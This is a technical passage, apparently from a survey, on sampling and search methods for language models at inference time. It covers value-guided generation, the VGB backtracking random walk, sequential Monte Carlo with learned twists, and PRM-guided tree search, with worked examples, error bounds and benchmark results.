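A method can improve on the base model and still score far below the best possible result. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes a string of random zeros and ones. With 20 digits, an answer that starts with 1 always scores 2/1,024. An answer that starts with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value after a first digit of 0 (the average score from there) is 1/1,024, half the value after 1, so the greedy method chooses 1 and scores about 0.002. Beam search guided by the same exact values does no better, even if it keeps 512 partial answers. Sampling from the target starts with 0 a third of the time and then always scores 1. Choosing the highest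 average can therefore miss a rare but excellent ending that sampling in proportion to value can still reach.

### How small errors build up

Sampling step by step has a different weakness when the values are slightly wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c. An answer is correct if it contains no c, so the target is a random string of a's and b's. The estimated values are too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise.

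Guidance then chooses the letter a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. Every answer is still correct, but answers with many a's are sampled too often. With ε = 10%, the probability of choosing a is 52.4%. In 100 letters, the average number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. In 10,000 letters, the average rises from 5,000 to 5,238, with a standard deviation of only 50, so the two distributions barely overlap. The shift grows in proportion to H, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to √H. The total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) therefore grows like ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

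In a second example, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the final score by e ≈ 2.72. Under the target distribution, about 73% of digits are therefore 1s. Suppose the estimate for each partial answer is the exact value from one step earlier. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but it is the same whether the new digit is 0 or 1, so guided generation produces the same output as direct generation.

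Such errors need not build up if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each equals the weighted average of the estimates one step later. The estimates in the three-letter example are inconsistent because the one after a b is lower than the average of those that follow it. Consistent estimates are the exact values for some slightly different score, so step-by-step sampling reaches that score's target, and the error doesn't grow with H. A developer can get consistent estimates by fine-tuning a copy of the base model and using the ratio of the two models' probabilities as the guide. A network that predicts values directly isn't guaranteed to give consistent estimates.

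### Deleting steps: the VGB random walk

The delayed estimates do help a method that can go back, because they reveal whether the previous digit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues' repair, called VGB, adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. At each move, the walk either adds a step to the current partial answer or deletes the last one. Let V̂ be the estimated value. From a partial answer s, the weights are:

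- for adding step a: π(a | s) · V̂(s, a)
- for deleting the last step: V̂(s)

The walk chooses a move with probability proportional to its weight. It cannot delete anything at the start, and from a complete answer it can only delete. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, which ensures that it settles into a stable long-run pattern. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026), which connects VGB with methods that resample many partial answers, writes out the probability of deletion without these pauses:

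P(delete) = V̂(s) / ( V̂(s) + Σₐ π(a | s) · V̂(s, a) )

With exact values, the sum in the denominator equals V(s), so the walk is equally likely to go forwards or back. With the delayed estimates, the walk deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%, so it recovers the guidance that step-by-step sampling missed.

In the long run, complete answers appear in exactly the target proportions, even if the estimates for partial answers are wrong. This is because a move from s to (s, a) and the move back have the same weight, π(s, a) · V̂(s, a), once each is multiplied by the base probability of its starting point. The process is therefore a random walk on a network of two-way links, and the time it spends at each point is proportional to the total weight of the links there. A complete answer y has only one link, with weight π(y)·score(y), which is its target probability apart from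 the constant Z.

For instance, if the estimate for A in the two-step example is 0.6 instead of 0.3, step-by-step guidance chooses A half the time and returns A2 in 50% of cases instead of 33%. VGB also goes to A too often, but once there it gives weight 0.6 to deleting A and only 0.3 to adding A2. Over a long walk, A2 accounts for a third of the visits to complete answers, as it should.

### What the guarantee costs and assumes

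Forward-only guidance takes H steps. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, VGB takes on the order of H²·(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms. A run of that length may stop in the middle of an answer, and the probability that it ends on a complete one is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), or 1 in 320 for H = 20 and ε = 1. With exact values, the long-run probability is 1/(2H), or 1 in 40. The user has to repeat the run until it ends on a complete answer, which raises the total number of steps to order H³. Making the walk stay longer at complete answers reduces the total to order H². If the steps are long blocks, each move also takes several draws, depending on per-step coverage.

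This still takes far less compute than sampling whole answers when their success rate falls exponentially with length. But the guarantee requires exact scores for complete answers and bounded errors at every partial answer. A small number of rollouts will often give an estimate of zero for a partial answer that could still succeed, which breaks the second condition.

Rohatgi and colleagues also proved a result that needs errors to be small only on average and does not need exact final scores. Under these conditions, VGB gives most of the target's answers a probability that is lower than the target's by at most a bounded factor. For H = 20, ε = 1 and all but 10% of the target, that factor is 38,400, and the required number of steps is of order 10¹². This shows that the error need not grow exponentially with length, but it is not a basis for choosing a budget.

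Even this weaker result requires a small average error on partial answers drawn from the target distribution. Learned predictors usually train on the base model's answers, which may include very few of the partial answers that are likely under the target, so a low training error does not show that the guarantee applies.

### Experiments with backtracking

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete answer to save time. The exact guarantee does not apply to this version. In the two-step example with the wrong estimate for A, this version returns A2 40% of the time, while the correct rate is 33% and forward-only guidance gives 50%.

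One experiment used a small transformer trained to write balanced strings of round and square brackets. Square brackets made up 80% of its training data, and it often failed when the first half of a string had only round ones. The researchers chose one such beginning, trained a value predictor on 10,000 completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
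|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Guidance without backtracking | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8, one token at a time | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32, eight tokens at a time | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB was far more accurate than guidance without backtracking and produced slightly more variety, but it took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of eight tokens at each position was more accurate than VGB and took about a third as many steps, so it would be better for someone who needed only one correct string. Momentum, which makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps.

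The researchers then gave the methods exact final scores and tested 12 difficult beginnings, comparing the positions of the opening brackets with those in the target distribution. VGB had a smaller error than forward-only guidance on all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39, but the version with momentum was no better than forward-only guidance. Sampling whole strings until one was correct, which gives the target distribution exactly, took more steps than VGB on 10 of the 12, but never much more than twice as many. VGB's advantage here was modest because the strings were short.

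In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases for a function that adds an item to a list. Across 1,000 valid test cases from each method, VGB matched the target distribution of list lengths better than forward-only guidance did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. Forward-only guidance had a slightly smaller error on the types of object in the lists, but the difference was within the margin of error. About 37% of each method's test cases were distinct.

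The gain also depended on the value predictor's input. Without exact final scores, VGB was more accurate than forward-only guidance when the predictor used the average of the model's internal states over all the tokens written so far, but not when it used only the state at the last token, perhaps because that state mostly reflects recent tokens and contains little information about earlier mistakes.

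Backtracking can help even without a trained predictor. The same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and direct generation succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual solution blocks forbidden tokens as they come up, but this can leave the model stuck in the middle of a word, and one output contained "hamburgars". VGB used a crude estimate that only checked for forbidden letters and assumed a fixed risk of failure for each remaining token. GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent.

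Researchers have since extended the walk to models that do not generate output from left to right. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in hidden tokens in any order, so the walk can hide any token again, not just the latest. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) covers continuous outputs, such as those of image models, and again finds that errors in the intermediate ratings slow the process down but do not change the distribution it approaches.

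### Backtracking to find a single answer

Someone who wants one correct answer, not a sample from the target, needs a different kind of value. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) define it as the average number of further draws the best possible method would need to reach a correct answer. Their method draws a next step and keeps it if this number falls. Otherwise it discards the step and draws again from the same place. They proved that when this number is known exactly, no method needs fewer draws on average, so being able to undo more than the latest step would not lower that average.

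When the numbers are estimates, the result depends on the type of error. If each query returns independent noise, a method can average several queries and still finish in a reasonable time. If the errors are fixed and chosen to mislead the method as much as possible, even estimates within a small percentage of the truth are not enough for an efficient method. When 1,000 draws remain, an error of 5% is 50 draws, far more than the progress from one good step. A neural network that always gives the same text the same rating is closer to the second case, because querying it again does not reveal its error.

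Azarmehr and colleagues tested a more error-tolerant variant on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With the better of two runs counted, the variant solved 81% of the puzzles using an average of 15,300 tokens, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74% using 19,200.

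## Running many partial answers in parallel and resampling them

VGB works on one partial answer and repairs a bad step by deleting it. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, instead works on many partial answers, called particles. It drops the ones that look poor and copies the ones that look good. The model can extend all the particles at the same time, so the method needs only as many rounds as the answer has steps.

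### The algorithm, and one run by hand

The method needs an estimated value V̂ for every partial answer. It starts with N empty answers and repeats three operations:

1. The base model extends each particle by one step.
2. The method gives each particle the weight V̂(new text)/V̂(old text), the factor by which the step changed its estimated value.
3. It draws N particles from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and continues from those.

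In the last round the actual score takes the place of V̂(new text), and the method returns one particle drawn in proportion to weight.

The product of these ratios over a whole answer is the final score divided by the starting value, because each intermediate estimate appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. As the number of particles grows, the distribution of outputs therefore approaches the target distribution even if the intermediate estimates are wrong, as long as none of them is zero for a partial answer that could still succeed.

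Take the two-step example with exact values and four particles. The value at the start is 0.54. Suppose that three particles go to A and one goes to B:

| Particle | Weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3/0.54 = 0.56 | 1/6 |
| A | 0.56 | 1/6 |
| A | 0.56 | 1/6 |
| B | 0.9/0.54 = 1.67 | 1/2 |

Suppose four draws from this set give two As and two Bs, which is the average result, and the model then finishes the As as A1 and A2 and both Bs as B1. A1 is wrong, so its weight is 0. A2 has weight 1/0.3 = 3.33, and each B1 has weight 1/0.9 = 1.11. The method returns A2 with probability 60% and B1 with probability 40%. A2 has the larger weight because successes from A are rare and the first round has already reduced the number of particles at A.

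With only four particles, a single run can be far from the target proportions of 33% A2 and 67% B1. Over all possible runs, the method returns A2 28.5% of the time and B1 67.3%, and finds no correct answer in the remaining 4.1%. Its success rate is 95.9%, compared with 95.5% for best-of-4 with an exact checker. Resampling gains almost nothing here because the answers are so short.

### Effective sample size and particle collapse

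The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread. If Wᵢ is particle i's share of the total weight,

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the run above, it is 1/(3 × (1/6)² + (1/2)²) = 3 after the first step and 1/(0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 2.27 after the second.

When the effective sample size is low, resampling fills the set with copies of a few particles, a problem called particle collapse or impoverishment. The copies diverge as the model extends them, but they keep the same beginning. Resampling loses particles even when all the weights are equal. Drawing 32 times with replacement from 32 equally weighted particles keeps only about 20 of them on average, and after roughly 60 such rounds all 32 descend from a single ancestor. If their shared beginning contains a mistake, later resampling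 cannot remove it.

A common precaution is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as N/2, and to keep multiplying each particle's weights together until then. Another is systematic resampling, which lays the particles' shares of the total weight end to end on a line and picks the particles found at N evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random offset. In the run above, B has half the weight and would get exactly two copies. If the weights were equal, every particle would survive.

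### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Particle filters first became popular for tasks such as locating a robot, where new evidence arrives at every step. But a language model's answer often has no score until it is complete. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo therefore trains a network, the twist function, to provide information about the ending at earlier steps. At each step, the ideal twist is proportional to the value of the partial answer.

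Zhao and colleagues train the twist contrastively. They raise its value on partial answers drawn from the target distribution and lower it on those drawn from the distribution the current twist implies, until the two distributions match. When samples from the target are too rare to collect, they use the method's own weighted particles instead.

A twist can also guide the choice of each token, just as a predicted value can. The weight of a particle is then the average twist one token later divided by the current twist, so it doesn't depend on which token is drawn. With a perfect twist, all the weights are equal and resampling is unnecessary.

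Zhao and colleagues tested both uses of a learned twist on a 33-million-parameter story model, with stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic as the target. Developers want such samples to study rare bad behaviour, but plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Weighting complete stories from the base model, without resampling, generally found none. Resampling with the twist eventually gave nearly exact samples from the target. Using the twist to choose tokens achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no noticeable difference. Resampling is therefore most useful when the method cannot directly guide the choice of each step, for example because the steps are long blocks of text.

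In a related toxicity test, contrastive training brought the output closer to the target than FUDGE did, with a KL divergence of 1.07 nats compared with 2.00. But it did worse than direct imitation on a task where the model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given ending. The divergence was 8.87 nats with the contrastive twist and 4.90 with a copy of the model trained directly to imitate the target.

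Others have built on this work. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses the same contrastive loss, with twists that guide each token, to generate text under fixed constraints. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies the method to mathematics and learns the values by regression on solutions sampled from the model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that guiding every token can require two forward passes per token, one to compute the base model's probabilities and one to compute the twist.

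### How many particles the guarantees require

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* gives two conditions under which sequential Monte Carlo samples accurately. The first is per-step coverage: the target distribution never makes a next step more than C times as likely as the base model does. The second is that the estimated values are close to the true ones. The paper measures closeness at each step by the χ²-divergence, which can be written as

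D = (average of V̂/V) × (average of V/V̂) − 1

with both averages taken over partial answers from the target. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, D is zero, because only relative errors affect the weights. If the estimate for A in the two-step example is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the averages are 4/3 and 5/6, and D is 0.11.

If D is at most D_max at every step, the total variation distance between the output and the target is at most

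√( H² · C · (D_max + 1) / N )

This bound requires a number of particles that grows with the square of the horizon. For H = 100, C = 2 and perfect values, it requires N = 100² × 2/0.1² = 2 million particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. With the 32 particles the researchers used in their main experiments, the bound is 25, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 1.

D is infinite if V̂ is zero for even one partial answer that could still succeed. A second version of the theorem uses the coverage profile instead of D, so severely underestimating a partial answer adds to the error only in proportion to how often the target reaches that partial answer. More particles do not reduce this part of the error, because a particle with an estimate of zero is dropped however large N is.

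Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, express the requirement through the consistency of the estimates. Suppose that no estimate differs from the weighted average of those one step later by more than a factor of 1 + ε, and that no step raises or lowers the estimated value by more than a factor of L. An error of at most δ then requires no more than

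N = L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ)

particles. For H = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is 32,000 with perfect consistency, 12 million with ε = 1% and about 10²⁹ with ε = 10%. The estimates must therefore become more consistent as answers get longer, with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/H, to keep the number manageable. Zhu and Lu also proved that, in the worst case, every sampling method needs time that grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For ε = 10% and H = 100 that is only about 600, so the exponential growth is real but may be far slower than the upper bound suggests.

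Their condition on L excludes right-or-wrong scoring, which many ordinary tasks use, because a wrong final answer with a score of zero lowers the value by an infinite factor. The per-step condition in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* allows such scores because it limits only how fast values can rise.

### Which limits are real

The number of particles has to grow somewhat, because resampling compares particles only with one another. In the earlier example, the base model writes random zeros and ones and each 1 multiplies the final score. If the factor is 2, two thirds of the digits are 1s under the target. When all the particles draw a 0 in the same round, their weights are equal and resampling cannot correct for it. With one particle, resampling never has any effect, so the method amounts to direct generation. Even with exact values, 62.7% of the output digits are 1s with four particles and 66.2%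 with 32.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* uses this example to prove that, even with exact values, sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles proportional to √H. The upper bound is loose in this example. For 100 digits, 32 particles already give an error of about 0.04, while the bound requires over a million to guarantee 0.1. The shortage of ones becomes visible only in much longer answers, such as one with 10,000 digits, which would have about 6,620 ones instead of 6,667, a difference of one standard deviation.

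The paper also proposes a fix that accepts or rejects each next step separately instead of comparing particles with one another. It keeps drawing next steps, accepting each with probability proportional to V̂(new text)/V̂(old text), until it has N particles. With one particle, this is ordinary step-by-step guidance, which is exact if the value estimates V̂ are exact. The method requires extra draws at each step.

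Imperfect estimates limit all myopic methods, which choose the partial answers to keep without using scores from later steps. For a sufficiently long horizon H, such a method needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles in the worst case, even if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and C is 2. The hard case is an answer made of blocks, where the first token of each block is a choice between two options and the estimates do not show which is better until the block ends. The rest of the block contains a smaller version of the same problem. Unlike a method that can backtrack, a myopic method must either guess by putting all its particles on one option or split them and have fewer left for the inner problem.

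This limit matters more in theory than in practice. For a horizon of a million steps, the formula gives only 1.3 particles. The upper bound is far higher, and nobody yet knows how many particles a good myopic method needs.

### Tests with a known target

Researchers can rarely check how well a method samples from its target, because they cannot sample from the target directly. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* avoids this problem with a task called prompt switching. The base distribution is Qwen3-0.6B's output distribution for one prompt, and the target is its output distribution for another. The exact value of a partial text is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, up to a constant.

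In one experiment the two prompts were identical, such as a request for a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom, so perfect value estimates would have left the output unchanged. The researchers distorted the estimates to favour another style, such as a news article, and made the distortion fade to nothing by the last of 64 tokens. They ran 32 particles with each of 50 distortions. Larger errors in the estimates went with output further from the target, with a correlation of 0.81. In a second experiment, with exact values and different prompts, the error grew as per-step coverage got worse. Both results agree with the theory. Sequential Monte Carlo also came closer to the target than best-of-n did, with 2 to 128 particles.

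The researchers then tested the particle method on competition mathematics, using a small Qwen2.5 model and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. They resampled after blocks of 64 or 128 tokens, and cut each block back to the end of a sentence or line because the process reward model scored text that stopped midway unreliably. They returned the particle with the highest final score. They ran this method and best-of-32 a hundred times on each problem. The particle method was at least as accurate on the vast majority of the MATH500 problems, and more accurate on most of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Earlier comparisons had reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems on which resampling reduced accuracy.

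The theory did not explain this success. On ten of the MATH500 problems, the researchers made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme and estimated the χ²-divergence at each setting. A larger divergence, which should mean worse sampling, often went with higher accuracy.

The suggested explanation is that extreme scores remove more of the wrong partial answers, though they also remove some correct ones. The two-step example shows how this can work. If a scorer rates A at 0 and B at 0.9, and the method returns a random finished particle without a final check, every surviving particle is at B and 90% of the answers are correct. With exact values and many particles, a third of the particles would be at A, and only 70% of the answers would be correct. The first scorer can never lead to A2, which makes its divergence from the target infinite, but someone who wants one correct answer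 doesn't need A2. Guarantees about matching the target are therefore little help in predicting how often such a user will succeed.

### Results with process reward models

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) compared particle filtering with other searches on MATH500. Each method was limited to 64 answers and used the same 7-billion-parameter scorer. DVTS is a form of beam search that runs several separate searches in parallel. The table shows accuracy in percent.

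| Base model | One greedy answer | Best-of-n | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering performed best with all four models, by the widest margin with the two general-purpose ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, 8 particles did as well as DVTS with a budget of 128. But the budget counts only generated answers, not calls to the scorer. Particle filtering calls the scorer after every step, whereas best-of-n calls it once per answer. The scorer here was also much larger than two of the base models. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running a reward model often adds considerable delay.

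They also depart from the theory by resampling in proportion to exp(score) rather than to the change in value, so the scores of earlier steps don't cancel. A particle that scores 0.9 at each of ten steps builds up about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one that scores 0.5 at each step, even if both end up correct. As a result, the output may not approach the distribution of correct answers no matter how many particles they use, and misleading early scores have a lasting effect.

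Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that early scores are misleading. A process reward model consistently overestimated the chance of success of partial solutions of 1,000 tokens. It also gave the particles scores that were too far apart when little distinguished them, which led to early collapse. Runs with a higher effective sample size tended to be more accurate.

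Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, divides the scores by a temperature before computing the weights:

temperature = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. With 32 particles, an effective sample size of 8 and a quarter of the steps done, the temperature is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so differences between scores count a third as much. The method applies this temperature only in the first half of the answer and only when the effective sample size is at most N/2. The method can also sample one further step from each particle, use that step's score to adjust the particle's weight, and then discard the step.

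On 128 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B, best-of-n solved 57.8%, plain particle filtering 60.2%, beam search 62.5% and the entropic version 66.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropic version led plain particle filtering by 0.8 points, or one problem. On the harder OmniMATH problems with the smaller model, plain particle filtering solved slightly fewer than best-of-n. The evidence for the remedy is encouraging but not strong, because the samples are so small.

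Running several separate groups of particles is a simpler protection against collapse, because one overrated particle can take over only its own group. Puri and colleagues tested this on 100 problems and found that groups of 16 particles improved faster with added compute than a single large group.

Some recent methods don't use a reward model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) weights particles by the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. This signal is noisier than a well-calibrated reward model's score, and one brief drop in uncertainty could make every particle a copy of a flawed line of reasoning. The method therefore rescales the weights as it runs and intervenes when the particles are about to become copies of one another. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026)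 uses confidence in a similar way for models that fill in hidden tokens in any order. Going from one particle to four raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49.3% to 52.1% for one model and from 51.9% to 56.4% for another.

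## Tree search over reasoning steps

Tree search arranges partial answers in a tree. Many versions keep the whole tree in memory, so they can return to a branch that looked poor at first, whereas a particle method cannot return to a partial answer once resampling has dropped it. The idea of tree search comes from board games. Its results with text have been mixed, and it is best suited to formal proof, where software checks every step.

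### Trees made of text

The root of the tree is the question, and every other node is the question plus the steps written so far. An edge adds one step, such as a line of text or a fixed number of tokens. A leaf is a node with nothing below it, either because the answer is complete or because the search has not continued it yet. In the two-step example, the root has the children A and B, and the complete answers A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2 are the leaves.

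A reasoning step has too many possible wordings to list, so the base model samples a few. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) end each step at a line break, sample a fixed number of steps at each node and rescale the sampled steps' probabilities to sum to 1. They also limit the depth of the tree. With only four steps per node and a depth of ten, a full tree would still have about a million leaves, so the search can build only selected parts of it.

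Some systems use larger nodes. Wei and colleagues describe trees in which each node is a complete solution and each edge is a rewrite of one solution into another, so the search looks for the best solution in the tree rather than the best path through it.

### Beam search over steps, and Tree of Thoughts

Step-level beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, N. In each round, the base model writes K possible next steps for each of them, a scorer rates the N × K results, and the search keeps the N with the highest scores. With N = 4 and K = 6, it rates 24 candidates per round and discards 20. The scorer is usually a process reward model, whereas classical beam search in translation ranked candidates by the model's own probability. With N = 1, step-level beam search becomes the greedy blockwise guidance that Mudgal and colleagues used.

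Beam search always keeps the top N partial answers, whereas particle filtering picks the survivors at random. Beam search therefore never loses a good candidate by chance, but the descendants of a single overrated partial answer can fill the beam. It also cannot return to a candidate it has discarded.

Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, uses the base model as the scorer. The model proposes several next steps, then rates how promising each resulting partial solution is. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8, the step 6 − 4 = 2 leaves 1, 2 and 8, which can still make 24 as (1 + 2) × 8, while the step 6 × 8 = 48 leaves 1, 4 and 48, which cannot. If the model rates the second position as hopeless, the search can drop it at once. The search can go level by level and keep the best few positions, or follow one branch and back up when the rating gets too low. The method needs no separately trained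 scorer, but it only works if the model's ratings distinguish dead ends from promising positions.

Greedy best-first search, a related method, always expands the highest-rated unexpanded node anywhere in the tree. It has no mechanism for exploring lower-rated nodes, so a few wrong ratings can keep it in one part of the tree for a long time.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also favours nodes with high scores, but it gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It repeats four phases:

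1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf.
2. Expansion: the base model writes several possible next steps from that leaf, and each becomes a new node.
3. Simulation: the search continues from a new node to a complete answer, which a scorer rates.
4. Backpropagation: the search adds this rating to the running total of every node on the path and raises each node's visit count by one.

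A common selection score, known as PUCT, is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the mean rating of the rollouts that took step a from node s, and P(s, a) is the base model's probability for that step. N(s) counts the visits to node s, and N(s, a) counts the visits to the child reached by step a. The constant c sets the strength of the bonus. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues give typical ranges of 1 to 4 for c and 16 to 128 for the number of rollouts per question.

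The table shows one selection with c = 1, at a node with 16 visits and three children:

| Step | Mean rating | Model's probability | Visits | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.218 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.080 | 0.480 |

The search selects step 2, although step 1 has the higher mean, because the mean for step 2 is based on only two visits. If the new rollout scores 0, the mean for step 2 drops to 0.40 and its selection score drops to 0.709. The selection score for step 1 rises slightly to 0.925, so the search selects step 1 for the next rollout.

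An older rule, UCT, uses the bonus c · √(ln N(s)/N(s, a)) (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). This bonus does not depend on the model's probabilities and is infinite for an unvisited child, so the search must try every child at least once. Under PUCT, the search can leave an improbable step untried for a long time.

Because text generation has no opponent, the search can run until its budget is used up and then return the highest-rated complete answer. Versions modelled on AlphaZero evaluate the new node with a value network instead of a simulation.

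Systems also differ in how they combine ratings when passing them back up the tree. According to Wei and colleagues, systems for mathematics usually average the ratings, while those that write code and run tests on it usually keep the maximum. Averaging reduces the effect of noisy ratings. Keeping the maximum works when the tests are reliable, because one program that passes is enough.

### Why success at board games does not carry over

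The search tree contains only steps that the base model has proposed, because there are too many possible steps to list. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, but a 20-token reasoning step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible wordings with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the model gives the right idea a probability of 5%, six samples miss it 74% of the time. If the node's children are fixed after its first expansion, further rollouts can't recover the missing idea. Sampling new children later helps with a 5% step, but not with one that the model almost never writes.

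Sampled steps may also differ only in wording, whereas different moves in Go give different positions. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran a beam search with 20 children per node on grade-school problems, using Llama-3.1-8B. They converted the continuations from each node into vectors that represent meaning. Most pairs of vectors had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Nodes with more similar continuations also tended to lead to fewer different final answers, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. A tree with 20 children per node may therefore contain only a few distinct ideas, and counting visits per node may count one idea as several.

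Most questions also have no rules that settle whether an answer is right, as a game's rules settle who won, so the search often has to score even complete answers with a reward model. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, show a beam search step in which a process reward model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct alternative at 0.76. More rollouts cannot correct such a mistake if the same model also misjudges how they end.

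### A direct comparison with best-of-n

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether tree search was worth its extra cost. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model built for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems that included AIME 2025. Best-of-8 drew eight complete solutions and kept the one with the highest score at its last step. For each tree search, they tested whether its results across the 23 sets were significantly worse than those of best-of-8:

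| Method | Mean accuracy | Significantly worse than best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | |
| Beam search (4 kept, 6 samples each) | 71.9% | no |
| Greedy choice among 6 steps | 71.6% | yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | no |
| Greedy choice among 20 steps | 71.2% | yes |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | yes |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% | |

None of the tree searches beat best-of-8, and they generated considerably more tokens. Except for best-first search, they completed about as many solutions as best-of-8, so the extra tokens went mostly into steps they rated and discarded.

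The results suggest that the process reward model, not the base model, was the main limit. The eight solutions included a correct one 79.8% of the time, so best-of-8 often passed over a correct solution. Choosing among 20 steps also worked slightly worse than choosing among 6. If the reward model had ranked individual steps correctly, more candidates would have helped, and greedy search would have been enough. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that kept sampling steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justified sampling more. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4%.

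The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This would explain why Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the ratings of complete solutions, held up better than the greedy searches. The scores were also less reliable on problem sets unlike those used to train the scorer.

The study tested only one base model with one scorer. In Puri and colleagues' test on MATH500, a form of beam search did beat best-of-n, but by much less with models specialised in mathematics than with general-purpose ones. The two studies' results are consistent if stepwise guidance helps weaker base models more, and helps most on problems that resemble the scorer's training data.

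### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Over-optimisation affects tree search as well as best-of-n. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports it for Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on two mathematics benchmarks. Search guided by a scorer did better than repeated sampling when there were few samples, but its advantage shrank as samples increased, and it eventually fell behind. This happened with both process reward models and networks trained to predict the final outcome.

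Tree search can move much further than best-of-n from the kind of text the scorer was trained on, because it uses the scorer to select candidates at every step. Song and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting loss of accuracy. Suppose that each step has a probability ε of offering an unfamiliar candidate, that the scorer then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each wrong choice lowers final accuracy by at least Δ. Over T steps, the loss is at least T·ε·ρ·Δ. With 20 steps, ε = 10%, ρ = 50% and Δ = 5 percentage points, accuracy falls by at least 5 points.

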